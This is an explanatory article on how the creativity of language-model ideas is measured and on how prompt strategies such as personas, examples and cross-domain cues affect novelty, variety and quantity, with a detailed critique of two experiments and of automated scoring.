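# Prompt strategies and the creativity of language-model ideas: novelty, variety and where the gains stop

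## How the creativity of a set of ideas is measured

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. People ask them for ideas for gifts, plots, research questions and products to sell. Many users and researchers try to get better ideas by changing the prompt, which is the wording of the request. They tell the model to answer as an engineer or a famous inventor, include an example idea, forbid obvious answers, or ask for some reasoning before the list. Whether these strategies make ideas more creative depends largely on what "more creative" means. Researchers measure at least five different things as creativity, and a strategy can raise one while lowering another.

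A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. A prompt $x$ therefore fixes a probability distribution over whole answers, $p(y \mid x)$, and each reply $y$ is one draw from it. Changing the prompt shifts the distribution, while repeating it in a new session, with no memory of earlier ones, gives another draw from the same distribution. With only one reply per prompt, a difference in quality could come from the prompts or from chance. This is why Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, sent each of ten prompts to each of twelve models a hundred times.

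### The tests and the scores

Studies of prompts mostly use tests of idea generation that psychologists developed long before chatbots existed. The most common is the Alternate Uses Task, which J. P. Guilford and colleagues published around 1960. It asks for as many uses as possible for an everyday object such as a brick, usually within a time limit. In *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers from 81 students and 81 new ChatGPT-4o chats. The students had three minutes per object to list uses for a shoe and a fork, and the chats received the same instructions. One student proposed painting with the fork. Another, from the group with higher originality scores, proposed laying it across an anthill as a bridge for the ants.

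The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking cover a wider range of tasks. *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted seven of the verbal tasks for language models. Besides unusual uses, these include improving a product, writing an imaginative story and imagining the consequences of something impossible, such as animals learning to talk. The original tests contain only a handful of questions, too few to compare models, so Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 write a hundred for each task.

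Both traditions score an answer in four ways. *Quantity*, which psychologists call fluency, is the number of valid ideas in the answer. *Category spread*, or flexibility, is the number of different kinds of idea in it. *Novelty*, or originality, is how unusual a single idea is. *Depth*, or elaboration, is how detailed and developed an idea is, which some researchers measure by counting characters. Most definitions of creativity require usefulness as well as novelty, but usefulness is not one of these four measures. For product ideas, researchers often measure it by asking consumers whether they would buy the product.

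*Diversity* is how much the ideas in a pool differ from one another, so a single idea has no diversity. A pool can be very diverse even if none of its ideas are new. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026), a study of product ideas for college students, measures novelty and diversity separately. It measures novelty by asking raters how new each idea seemed "relative to other products you have seen", and diversity by comparing the ideas only with each other.

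Two invented answers to the brick question show how far the scores can separate.

| First list | Kind of use | Second list | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a wall | Construction | Saw bricks to different lengths and play them as a xylophone | Musical instrument |
| Hold a door open | Weight | Drill holes in one and blow it as a flute | Musical instrument |
| Knock in a tent peg | Tool | Stretch a wire across one for a one-string bass | Musical instrument |
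| Lift it for exercise | Sport | Grind one to grit and fill a pair of maracas | Musical instrument |
| Edge a flower bed | Gardening | Hang thin slices as a wind chime | Musical instrument |
| Stand a hot pan on it | Cooking | Scrape a coin along the side for rhythm | Musical instrument |

Both answers score six for quantity. For category spread, the left answer scores six and the right scores one. A rater using a five-point novelty scale might give every use on the left a 1 and every use on the right a 4. The left answer is better for someone who wants a varied list, and the right for someone who wants a single surprising idea.

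Suppose a hundred people ask the same question in separate sessions and each receives six ideas. If every session returns the same six ideas from different categories, each person gets a varied answer, but the pool of 600 contains only six distinct ideas. If each session instead returns six unusual ideas of one kind, and the kind differs between sessions (instruments in one, cosmetics in another), each person gets a narrow answer, but the pool is very diverse. High category spread within answers therefore doesn't imply a diverse pool, and studies that report only one of the two don't establish the other.

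### Putting a number on difference

Counting categories works when somebody has drawn up the categories. The usual alternative starts from an embedding model, a neural network that converts a text into a long list of numbers (a vector) such that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Terwiesch and colleagues used one that gives 512 numbers per idea. The cosine similarity of two ideas with vectors $a$ and $b$ is

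$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}.$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Negative values can occur but rarely do with real texts. For a pool of $n$ ideas, the mean pairwise similarity averages this over every pair:

$$\bar{s}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(x_i,x_j).$$

For example, if three ideas have the vectors $(3,4)$, $(4,3)$ and $(5,0)$, each of length 5, their pairwise cosines are $24/25=0.96$, $15/25=0.60$ and $20/25=0.80$, so the mean is $\bar{s}\approx 0.79$. Most studies report either this mean, where lower means more diverse, or one minus it, where higher means more diverse.

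An average over pairs can hide duplicates. Suppose six ideas form three pairs of near-twins, with a distance (one minus the cosine) of 0.1 inside each pair and 0.8 between ideas from different pairs. Of the fifteen possible pairs, three are close and twelve are far apart, so the mean distance is $(3\times0.1+12\times0.8)/15=0.66$, which looks high even though every idea has a near copy. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) therefore adds the mean nearest-neighbour distance, which is the average distance between each idea and the one most like it. In this example it is 0.1. Other studies compare each idea with the average vector of the rest, or link any two ideas above a fixed similarity and count each resulting cluster as one concept.

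Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, went back to categories. They gave each idea for a fitness product three labels: an industry context $c$ (nine options, such as strength or cardio), a psychological need $u$ (nine) and a product form $f$ (ten). From these come

$$T_{\text{cat}}=|\{c_i\}|+|\{u_i\}|+|\{f_i\}|,\qquad T_{\text{comb}}=|\{(c_i,u_i,f_i)\}|,$$

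where the bars count distinct items. $T_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of labels that the pool covers, at most 28, and $T_{\text{comb}}$ the number of distinct three-way combinations, at most $9\times9\times10=810$. Their third measure, $d$, is the average number of labels on which two ideas differ. One of their examples pairs a cardio subscription that serves progress with a piece of smart strength equipment that also serves progress. Together the two cover five labels and two combinations, and they differ on two labels out of three, so $T_{\text{cat}}=5$, $T_{\text{comb}}=2$ and $d=2$.

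The same labels also measure how far apart sessions start, by comparing only the first idea of each, and how many new labels each further idea adds within a session. Deng and colleagues fit a straight line to the running total of new labels and use its slope, which is at most three labels per idea, as an index of fixation, the narrowing of later ideas by earlier ones. Category counts grow with the size of the pool, so they can be compared fairly only between pools of equal size. Deng and colleagues therefore repeatedly draw ten sessions of ten ideas from each condition.

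### Who gives the novelty score

Human ratings are the reference for measuring creativity. In the standard method, the consensual assessment technique, several people with knowledge of the field score every idea independently and the researchers average the scores. Domanti and colleagues used two trained raters, who scored ideas from 1 to 5 for uncommonness, remoteness from ordinary thinking and cleverness. The raters agreed very closely (a reliability of 0.93, where 1 is perfect). But 94% of the scores were 2, so the ratings pick out a few striking ideas and barely distinguish among the rest.

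The other difficulty is the number of ideas. Haase and colleagues collected more than 566,000, which no panel could read. The oldest automatic substitute is semantic distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity between the object and the proposed use. Domanti and colleagues cite the example of using a shovel to fling tennis balls for a dog, which has a cosine of 0.37 and so a distance of 0.63. In validation studies, semantic distance correlates weakly with human scores, at about 0.20. Newer scorers are language models fine-tuned on human ratings. OCSAI was trained on 27,217 rated answers and has reached correlations as high as 0.81, and CLAUS was trained on 136,621 answers in twelve languages.

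Those figures come mostly from answers that people wrote. In Domanti and colleagues' data, OCSAI's correlation with the human raters was 0.59 on the student answers alone but only 0.28 on the mixture of student and ChatGPT-4o answers. Good performance on human ideas evidently does not carry over to machine ideas, which are the only ideas that a study of prompts scores.

The third option is to ask a general-purpose model for a rating, as Zhao and colleagues did with GPT-4. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared six such judges with three trained people on 1,103 ideas, all written by humans. The judges' average score correlated with the human scores at 0.50, and individual judges' correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.52. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test on marketing tasks, agreement between a judge's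 ranking of models and the human ranking varied from 0.04 to 0.60, depending on the judge and the type of task.

Judges also tend to score machine text too high. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a judge that gave every model-written story perfect marks for originality and other qualities, even though nothing in the texts indicated who wrote them. Identical scores like these can't be used to rank two prompts.

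*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared three families of measure (a language-model judge, embedding distances and counts of shared word sequences). The measures agreed on which generation methods give more novel or more diverse output, but agreed much less on which of ten replies to the same request was the most novel. A mean score over hundreds of answers can therefore support a claim about a prompt, but the score of one idea is weak evidence.

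### Longer ideas score higher

Haase and colleagues found that the length of an idea correlates with its automated originality score at $r=0.35$, so length accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. This doesn't prove that the scoring is biased toward longer ideas, since a more original idea may take more words to explain. When they subtracted the part of the score that length predicts and ranked the twelve models again, the top model stayed first and one terse model rose from sixth to third.

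Domanti and colleagues ran a more informative test. They reduced each answer to its core idea and scored everything again, following earlier work that shortened a paragraph about filling a shoe with sand and pebbles to "Portable Zen Garden". The human results in the comparison come from the half of the students with the higher originality scores.

| Scorer | Full answers: ChatGPT-4o | Full answers: students | Core idea only: ChatGPT-4o | Core idea only: students |
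|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCSAI | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.77 | 2.80 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 | 3.09 | 3.02 | 3.10 |
| ChatGPT-4o as judge | 3.49 | 3.07 | 2.06 | 2.78 |

All three scorers rated the machine higher on full answers and the students higher on core ideas, though OCSAI's gap on core ideas is tiny and narrowly misses statistical significance. Trained humans had already rated these students higher on the full answers. The score ChatGPT-4o gave its own ideas fell by 1.43 points when the detail was removed. Removing detail probably overcorrects for some answers, since an idea's novelty may lie in the detail. Still, a prompt that only makes a model write longer entries can raise its automated novelty score. The brick instruments above would also benefit, because they are longer than the common uses beside them.

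### Wording or content

One disputed weakness of embedding measures is that they respond to wording as well as to ideas. Deng and colleagues quote two ideas from human participants that both amount to eating plenty of fruit but have a cosine similarity of only 0.37 because they are worded differently. Two ideas from a model, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, score 0.71, largely because both descriptions mention sensors, tracking and a companion app. Since people vary their phrasing more than models do, a measure that responds to phrasing will exaggerate the diversity of human pools and understate that of model pools. Most of the evidence that models produce less diverse ideas than people rests on embedding measures.

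Terwiesch and colleagues tested how much of the measured similarity among GPT-4's ideas comes from writing style. They used 200 student ideas and 200 GPT-4 ideas, 100 from a zero-shot prompt (no example ideas) and 100 from a few-shot prompt (several examples). Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote all 400 in the same neutral product-listing voice, without first person, questions or invented features, and within five words of the original length. Before the rewriting, the cosine similarity among embeddings of the zero-shot ideas was 0.193 higher than among those of the student ideas. Afterwards the gap was 0.154, or 80% of its original size. For the few-shot ideas, the gap went from 0.207 to 0.186, or 90% of its original size.

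In the student ideas, style accounts for at most a fifth of the gap, and topic accounts for the rest. This result may not fully apply to Deng and colleagues' fruit ideas. The student ideas averaged 63 words, while the fruit ideas are about a dozen words long, and word choice probably matters more in such short texts.

Rewriting also leaves the kettlebell and the jump rope as similar as they were, since the sensors and app are features of the products, not of the phrasing. Whether two gadgets with the same electronics are one idea or two depends on what should count as the same. Deng and colleagues' labels might well give both "smart equipment" and the same psychological need. The two would then differ on one label out of three, so they would count as fairly similar by category as well.

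Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *StructSim*, try to settle such cases by separating the core of an idea from its supporting parts, and how it works from what it is made of. For example, pressurised carbon dioxide and near-critical water are two ways to wash clothes with less water. Both clean with a pressurised fluid, and experts call them similar, but embeddings give weight to their different vocabulary. The structural measure agreed with expert judgments 31% better than the best embedding measure tested. However, it relies on a language model to break down each idea, and the judgments came from twelve experts.

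Texts can also be uniform in style without being uniform in content. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, compared about 800 human and 800 machine essays on the same topics, using one embedding model for meaning and another for style. Mean pairwise distance in meaning was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the machine essays. In style it was 0.348 and 0.089. Because the topics were fixed in advance, the essays had little room to differ in content, so this result is not evidence against a content gap in open-ended idea generation. The style gap does show how much an embedding that mixes style with content could understate the variety of ideas in uniformly written texts.

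Deng and colleagues also compared both kinds of measure on a common scale. They drew 100 pools of 100 ideas each from humans and from GPT-4o with a plain prompt, then divided the human-model gap on each measure by the spread of the pool scores. The gap was between 5.0 and 6.8 on the three category measures. On the two embedding measures, it was 16.4 for similarity to the average of the other ideas and 4.6 for the percentage of unique concepts. Embeddings therefore don't always inflate the gap, but the popular similarity measure does. The human pools were more diverse on all five measures, so the direction of the gap is much more certain than its size.

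## Two direct tests of prompt strategies

Two experiments each compared several prompt strategies on the same task. One, from 2024, scored eight answers from a single model that is now long out of date. The other, from 2026, collected 12,000 answers from twelve models. In both, a persona raised novelty and an example idea did not. The experiments used different models, tasks and scoring methods, which makes this agreement somewhat more convincing. The 2024 experiment is weak evidence on its own and is useful mainly because it scored category spread and depth for every prompt, which the 2026 one did not.

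### Eight prompts for a flying car

Chang, in *Prompts for Creativity in Design*, presents a method of writing prompts called GPS, short for goal, prompt and strategy. The user starts from a template with slots for who is answering, who the result is for, what the problem is and what output the user wants, then adds a strategy, such as an example idea or an unlikely role. To test the method, Chang and a co-author, Tong Li, asked ChatGPT 3.5 for ways to design a car that can fly.

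Their direct question contained nothing else. The template version told the model to imagine it was an engineer, said the car should save school teachers commuting time and ease traffic, and asked for as many ideas as possible. Six more prompts built on the template. One added an example (magnetic power that makes the car hover), one replaced the engineer with an eight-year-old child, and one did both. Another said the car would also fly in space, and another told the model to ask itself questions and answer them. The last asked for alternative approaches as a follow-up in the template prompt's session. Each of the other prompts had its own session.

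The two researchers counted the ideas in each answer. Each also judged how many kinds of idea it contained and rated its novelty and depth from 0 to 10. The table gives their averages.

| Prompt | Quantity | Category spread | Novelty | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Template, with engineer | 25 | 12 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Template plus one example | 16 | 16 | 4 | 3.5 |
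| Template plus example, child persona | 20 | 14.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Template, child persona | 21 | 17.5 | 7.75 | 3 |
| Template plus space setting | 27 | 18 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| Template plus self-questioning | 37 | 14 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Template, then a request for alternatives | 24 | 12 | 7.5 | 3 |

The template scores higher than the direct question on every measure, and five times as high on quantity. But unlike the direct question, the template asks for many ideas, so the jump in quantity may show only that the model follows instructions. The template also adds a role, an audience and a goal, and the design doesn't separate their effects. The template is the fairer baseline for judging the six strategies, and the changes relative to it are as follows.

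| Change to the template | Quantity | Category spread | Novelty | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example | −36% | +33% | −11% | +40% |
| Example and child persona | −20% | +21% | +67% | 0% |
| Child persona | −16% | +46% | +72% | +20% |
| Space setting | +8% | +50% | −39% | +40% |
| Self-questioning | +48% | +17% | +56% | 0% |
| Request for alternatives | −4% | 0% | +67% | +20% |
| Average | −3% | +28% | +35% | +20% |

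These averages match the published ones, but some of the published gains in category spread over the direct question don't match the scores. The average gain is published as 166% and the smallest as 80%. The seven scores listed below the direct question's score of 5 average 14.9, a gain of 197%, and the lowest is 12, a gain of 140%. These errors don't change the conclusions.

The two researchers' conclusions go further than their table supports. They state that the prompts with an example, a child persona or both reduced quantity and raised the other three measures, but this is true only of the prompt that used the child persona alone. The example by itself lowered novelty from 4.5 to 4, and the example with the child persona left depth at 2.5. The researchers also conclude that the strategies as a group strengthen category spread, novelty and depth, but only one of the six, the child persona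 alone, raised all three. The space setting cut novelty by more than a third, self-questioning did not change depth, and the request for alternatives did not widen the category spread.

Four of the prompts happen to form a small factorial design, with the engineer or the child and with or without the example, so they show the effect of each change slightly better than the table of changes does. Replacing the engineer with the child raised novelty by 3.25 points without the example and by 3.5 points with it. Adding the example lowered novelty by 0.5 points with the engineer and by 0.25 with the child. The example's effects on category spread and depth changed direction with the role. It added four kinds of idea with the engineer and removed three with the child, and it raised depth by a point with one role and lowered it by half a point with the other. Perhaps examples do interact with roles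 in this way, but chance could produce the same pattern.

A different problem affects the quantity column, where the counting rule seems to change between rows. The answer to the direct question has five numbered headings with nine sentences under them, and it scored 5. The template answer has twelve headings with 25 short entries under them, and it scored 25. Counting headings in both answers gives a rise from 5 to 12, and counting what is beneath them gives a rise from 9 to 25, so either way quantity grows between two and three times, not fivefold. There is a case for the researchers' choice, since the sentences in the direct answer mostly elaborate on their headings, while the template's entries ("folding wings", "skyports") are separate proposals. But in the slides, Chang counts the same template answer as 12 items. Adding the example therefore raises quantity from 12 to 16 on Chang's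 count but lowers it from 25 to 16 in the table.

Category spread is not much more reliable. In the answer to the example prompt, each of the 16 ideas counts as its own category, so the category score adds nothing to the quantity score. A stricter rater could easily have merged electric propulsion, solar panels and energy storage into one category.

Depth never passed 3.5 out of 10. Most entries are only a sentence or two long, and the largest gain in depth, 40%, is a single point on the scale. Different prompts also produced some of the same ideas. The child persona produced rocket boosters both with and without the example, and inflatable wings came from both the child persona and the request for alternatives. Magnetic levitation appeared after the request for alternatives, which mentioned no magnets, and the researchers rated it above 8 for novelty. They did not count the same idea as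 original when the prompt had supplied it as an example. This rule is reasonable, but it lowers the novelty score of any prompt that contains an example. The effect is probably small here. Even if the raters gave the magnetic idea a zero when the prompt supplied it, the other fifteen ideas in that answer would average about 4.3, slightly below the template's 4.5.

The two researchers ran each prompt only once, on one task and one model. They wrote the prompts and rated the answers themselves, and they could hardly have rated blind when a child-persona answer opened with "Wow, designing a flying car for teachers sounds so cool!" One of them also doubted that some of the ideas for the space setting were usable, such as teleportation or teaching remotely through augmented reality. Quarter-point scores such as 7.75 are odd for an average over 21 separately rated ideas, so they either rounded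 or gave each answer a single overall mark. The child persona's effect on novelty is the result in the table most likely to hold up if the test were repeated, because it is large and appears in both comparisons.

### Ten prompts for a plastic bottle

To account for chance, Haase and colleagues sent each of ten prompts to twelve models a hundred times in December 2025, always asking for uses of a plastic bottle. They included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT 5.1 and 5.2, Grok 4.1 and several open-weight models, all at their default settings. An automatic scorer from the OCSAI line rated each idea from 1 to 5. An answer's novelty is the average rating of its ideas, and its quantity is the number of valid ideas. Of the 12,000 answers, 130 have no novelty score because the scoring service timed out.

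The baseline prompt asked for "all kinds of things you could do with a plastic bottle". Five prompts added a strategy, and four made changes intended to be minor. The averages below cover all twelve models.

| Prompt | What it adds to the baseline or changes in it | Novelty | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 3.49 | 57.6 |
| One example | A bottle that dispenses yarn without tangling | 3.48 | 49.5 |
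| Cross-domain cues | Treat the bottle as raw material; think across art, survival, education, science fiction | 3.88 | 55.4 |
| Avoid the obvious | No generic ideas, no repeated themes | 3.81 | 24.3 |
| Think first | Questions about the bottle's features and possible contexts before the list | 3.46 | 61.3 |
| Creative persona | "You are the most creative person on the planet" | 3.89 | 20.5 |
| Rewording | Similar request in other words | 3.63 | 62.5 |
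| Reordering | Similar content in another order | 3.59 | 55.0 |
| Format rule | No titles or colons | 3.51 | 46.3 |
| Spelling errors | Typos and stray punctuation | 3.48 | 55.6 |

The cross-domain cues, the instruction to avoid the obvious, and the creative persona each raise novelty by 0.3 to 0.4 points. The example and the think-first prompt leave it unchanged. The creative persona cuts quantity by 64%, and the instruction to avoid the obvious cuts it by 58%. The cross-domain cues raise novelty by nearly the same amount as the persona but barely reduce quantity.

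The baseline prompt, like the strategy prompts, ends with a fixed instruction to list "all the original and creative ideas" as short one-line entries. The gains in the table therefore come on top of a request for originality, and a bare question might have left more room for improvement. Among the supposedly minor changes, typos had no effect on novelty, while rewording raised it by 0.14 points and reordering by 0.10. But the reworded prompt asks for "inventive, unusual, or imaginative ideas" and the reordered one for "inventive, surprising, or resourceful purposes", so these gains are better evidence about the effect of requesting unusual ideas than about the effect of paraphrase.

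A gain of 0.4 covers a tenth of a scale that runs from 1 to 5. In the flying-car test, the child persona gained 3.25 points on a scale from 0 to 10, about a third of the range. The personas, tasks and models differ, but part of the gap probably comes from the raters, since two people who expect an unusual role to bring unusual ideas will tend to find them. OCSAI has weaknesses too, including the low correlation with human raters (0.28) that Domanti and colleagues found on a mixture of human and machine ideas. Still, 0.4 is large compared with the change in a typical model's average novelty from one run to the next, which is only about 0.1.

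The effect of a strategy also differed between models, sometimes by a large amount. Moving from the baseline to the creative persona raised novelty by 0.87 for Grok 4.1 and 0.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but by only 0.12 for Llama 3.3 and 0.11 for the ordinary version of Qwen 3. No strategy was best for every model. The persona gave the highest novelty for five of the twelve models, the cross-domain cues for another five, and the instruction to avoid the obvious for GPT 5.2 and its open-weight relative GPT OSS. The choice of model can also matter more than the choice of prompt. Gemini 3 Pro scored 4.03 with the baseline, higher than eight of the other eleven models scored with the persona.

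This test doesn't measure depth, because the instructions demanded one-line ideas. Haase and colleagues assessed variety mainly by checking for repeated wording. They found that 99.5% of GPT 5.1's ideas were unique strings, while Gemma 3 repeated specific phrases in 64% of its outputs. The ban on titles and colons made many answers converge on the same sentence, with more than a hundred exact copies of common ideas such as a miniature greenhouse. But exact matching counts two differently worded bottle planters as two ideas, so a list of 200 unique strings may cover far fewer than 200 uses.

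Results from one object are also weak evidence for general claims about prompts, but the trade-offs do seem to hold more widely. *IDEAFix* (2026) evaluated prompts meant to free models from habitual ideas and found that no method was best on all of quantity, novelty, rarity and diversity.

### How much the prompt explains

Haase and colleagues also ask how much of the variation in scores comes from the prompt, the model and chance. They write the score of model $m$ with prompt $p$ on run $r$ as

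$$Y_{mpr}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_p+(\alpha\beta)_{mp}+\varepsilon_{mpr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$ tends to lie above or below it, and $\beta_p$ is the same for prompt $p$. The term $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ captures how unusually well or badly a particular model responds to a particular prompt, as Grok does to the persona. The remainder, $\varepsilon_{mpr}$, is the difference between repeated runs of the same model with the same prompt. Each term's share is its variance (the average squared distance from its mean) divided by the total variance.

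| Source of variation | Novelty | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model and prompt in combination | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs | 11% | 34% |

Prompt and model affect novelty about equally. The standard deviation of average novelty is 0.17 across the ten prompts and 0.18 across the twelve models.

The creative persona cuts the average list by nearly two thirds, from 57.6 ideas to 20.5, yet prompts account for only 4% of the variation in the number of ideas. That share is small because it is measured against all the variation in the experiment, and the number of ideas varied widely between models. Mistral Nemo averaged 11 ideas per answer, Gemini 3 Pro 14, GPT 5.1 153 and GPT 5.2 158.

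The published averages are enough to check this. The ten prompt averages for quantity range from 20.5 to 62.5, with a standard deviation of about 15 ideas, while the twelve model averages have a standard deviation of about 51. The variances are therefore roughly 2,590 for models and 218 for prompts, a ratio of about twelve to one, which matches the ratio of the two published shares. The variance among prompts is small partly because eight of the ten gave similar quantities, between 46 and 63, and only two had a strong effect.

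Much of the model share comes from GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2, which wrote 57% of all the baseline ideas and account for two thirds of the persona's total reduction. Without them, the persona still halves the average list, from 29.8 ideas to 14.9, but the ratio of model variance to prompt variance falls from twelve to one to about three to one. The persona shortened the lists of all twelve models, by between 15% (Mistral Nemo) and 76% (GPT 5.2). The 4% therefore depends on this selection of models and prompts, and is a poor guide to how far a prompt can change the length of a list for someone who uses one model. None of the prompts asked for a particular number of ideas, and one that asked for exactly 100 would presumably have changed quantity a great deal.

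Similarly, more than nine tenths of the 34% of variance attributed to repeated runs comes from GPT 5.1 and the two versions of Qwen 3, whose lists varied widely in length from run to run. Gemini 3 Pro's baseline list, by contrast, averaged 13.3 ideas with a standard deviation of 2.6.

### Whether shorter lists raise the average

The two prompts that shorten lists the most are also among the three with the highest novelty. They may raise novelty only by making the model stop before it reaches its least novel ideas. An answer's novelty score is an average, so dropping those ideas raises it without changing the others. Haase and colleagues similarly note that producing many ideas lowers the average score of GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2. Applying this to prompts is an inference, since neither experiment held the number of ideas fixed.

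The averages leave room for it. With the baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed 44.9 ideas with an average novelty of 3.50, and with the persona 15.0 ideas averaging 4.26. Suppose the persona answer were simply the best third of the baseline answer. The other 29.9 ideas would then have to average

$$\frac{44.9\times3.50-15.0\times4.26}{29.9}\approx3.12,$$

which is an unremarkable score. Selection alone could produce the whole gain.

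Other parts of the data count against such a simple explanation. With the cross-domain cues, Claude listed more ideas than with the baseline (59.4) and still scored 4.01 for novelty, so a prompt can raise novelty without shortening the list. Mistral Nemo wrote the shortest lists and had the second-lowest novelty, while GPT 5.1 wrote some of the longest and had the second-highest. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, cite research in which a model's later ideas tend to be more novel than its earlier ones, as happens with people. If that applies here, a model that merely stops early keeps its more ordinary ideas, and its average novelty should fall.

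Idea length could also raise scores, because automatic scorers favour longer entries and a model that writes fewer ideas may develop each one further. The effect is probably modest. When Domanti and colleagues cut ChatGPT-4o's ideas down to their core, OCSAI's average score fell by 0.10, a quarter of the gain from the persona. They tested a different model on different objects, so the comparison is only rough.

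The average may be the wrong comparison for a user who will pick a few ideas and discard the rest. Claude's cross-domain list had about 59 ideas averaging 4.01, while the persona list had 15 averaging 4.26. If the scores within the long list have a standard deviation of just 0.2, its best 15 ideas also average 4.26. Domanti and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.55 in OCSAI's scores for ChatGPT-4o's ideas, so the best quarter of the long list probably has a higher average than the short list. Someone still has to find those ideas, and a score for a single idea doesn't help much with that.

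### One run per prompt

The flying-car test drew one answer from each prompt, and the bottle data show how badly that can mislead. With the baseline, GPT 5.1 listed 216 ideas on average, and with the example 183, so the example appears to cost 33 ideas. But the standard deviations across runs were 132 and 155. The difference between one run of each therefore has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{132^2+155^2}\approx 203.$$

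If both distributions were bell curves, a crude assumption for counts that can't fall below zero, a researcher who ran each prompt once would see the example prompt produce the longer list about 44% of the time. Even a hundred runs of each would not settle which prompt produces longer lists on average, because the standard error of the difference would be about 20 ideas and the gap of 33 is only 1.6 times that. A researcher would need about 300 runs per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

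Novelty scores are steadier, and for some models one run of each prompt would be enough. GPT 5.1's average rose from 3.62 with the baseline to 4.25 with the persona, with run-to-run standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.09, so a single pair of runs would almost never put the two prompts in the wrong order. Llama 3.3's average rose only from 3.39 to 3.51, with standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.14, and by the same rough calculation more than one pair in five would be in the wrong order. Nobody can tell which case applies without running the prompts many times. For ten of the twelve models, novelty also varied more between runs with the persona than with the baseline.

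Haase and colleagues compare testing each prompt once to the fixed-effect fallacy in psychology, in which researchers treat a study's test items as if no others could have been chosen. With one answer per prompt, random variation between answers gets counted as part of the prompt's effect. They suspect that many published differences between prompts are noise of this kind. In their data, average novelty settles after relatively few runs, but estimating how often a prompt yields an exceptional answer takes 50 or more. Grok 4.1 wrote 66 of the answers in the top 1% for novelty, five and a half times its expected share. Yet it ranked first of the twelve models with the creative persona and eleventh with the think-first prompt, so comparing models on a single prompt is also risky.

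The problem extends beyond plastic bottles. In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) gave fourteen models the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns as different in meaning as possible and scores the average distance between them. Each model took the test a hundred times. GPT-4o beat the average person in 33 runs and fell short in 67, so a study with one run could have found either result. GPT-4.5 beat the average person in 94 runs. They also found that the same prompt detail can help one model and hurt another. Naming the test in the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the 49th percentile of human scores to the 78th, but lowered a small DeepSeek model from the 33rd to the 23rd.

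ChatGPT 3.5 answered each flying-car prompt only once, so it is unknown how much its number of ideas varies between runs. If it varied as little as Llama 3.3's did with the baseline prompt (a standard deviation of 1.4 on an average of 19), the fall from 25 ideas to 16 after the example would be far too large to be chance, leaving aside the question of how to count ideas. If it varied as much as the ordinary Qwen 3's (63 on an average of 66), a gap of nine ideas would be well within chance variation.

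## Why different prompts return the same ideas

Repeated runs of one prompt often produce the same ideas, and so do runs of different prompts, as with the rocket boosters and inflatable wings in the flying-car test. In the *IDEAFix* tests, ideas stayed similar across five models despite 25 different prompts. Deng and colleagues explain this overlap with two mechanisms. *Knowledge partitioning* means that different people know different things and so start from different places. Separate sessions of one model lack it because they all draw from the same distribution. *Fixation* means that earlier ideas in a session narrow the later ones.

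### How many authors become one distribution

One of Deng and colleagues' examples is a birdwatcher who, asked for a fitness product, might propose a hiking app that plans routes around migration seasons. A software engineer who likes sitting down might propose a workout game. Neither is likely to have the other's idea, but a language model learns from text by both. In pre-training, the first pass over a huge body of text, the model learns to predict each next token whoever wrote it. Ideally it ends up with a weighted average of its authors' distributions,

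$$p_{\text{pre}}(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y\mid x),$$

where $p_i(y\mid x)$ is the probability that author $i$ would answer request $x$ with $y$, and $w_i$ is that author's weight in the relevant text.

Deng and colleagues argue that this pooling causes convergence because draws from an average reflect central tendencies, but this part of the argument looks weak. Drawing an answer from the average is mathematically the same as picking author $i$ with probability $w_i$ and then drawing an answer from that author. Ninety-nine independent draws would therefore vary as much as the answers of 99 authors picked the same way. Pooling favours people who write a lot, but sessions would be more alike than people only if something else concentrated the distribution.

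Post-training can do so. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers and then adjust it toward answers that people, or other models, prefer. Raters disagree, and the training usually merges their verdicts into one reward score $r(y)$. If it also penalises departures from the earlier distribution, as is common, the ideal result is

$$p_{\text{post}}(y\mid x)\propto p_{\text{pre}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

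where a smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more influence. Suppose a wristband and a skipping-rope game start out equally likely, and 60% of raters prefer the wristband. With rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 and $\beta=0.1$, the wristband becomes $e^{2}\approx7.4$ times as likely as the game. A 60–40 split among raters turns into an 88–12 split among sessions.

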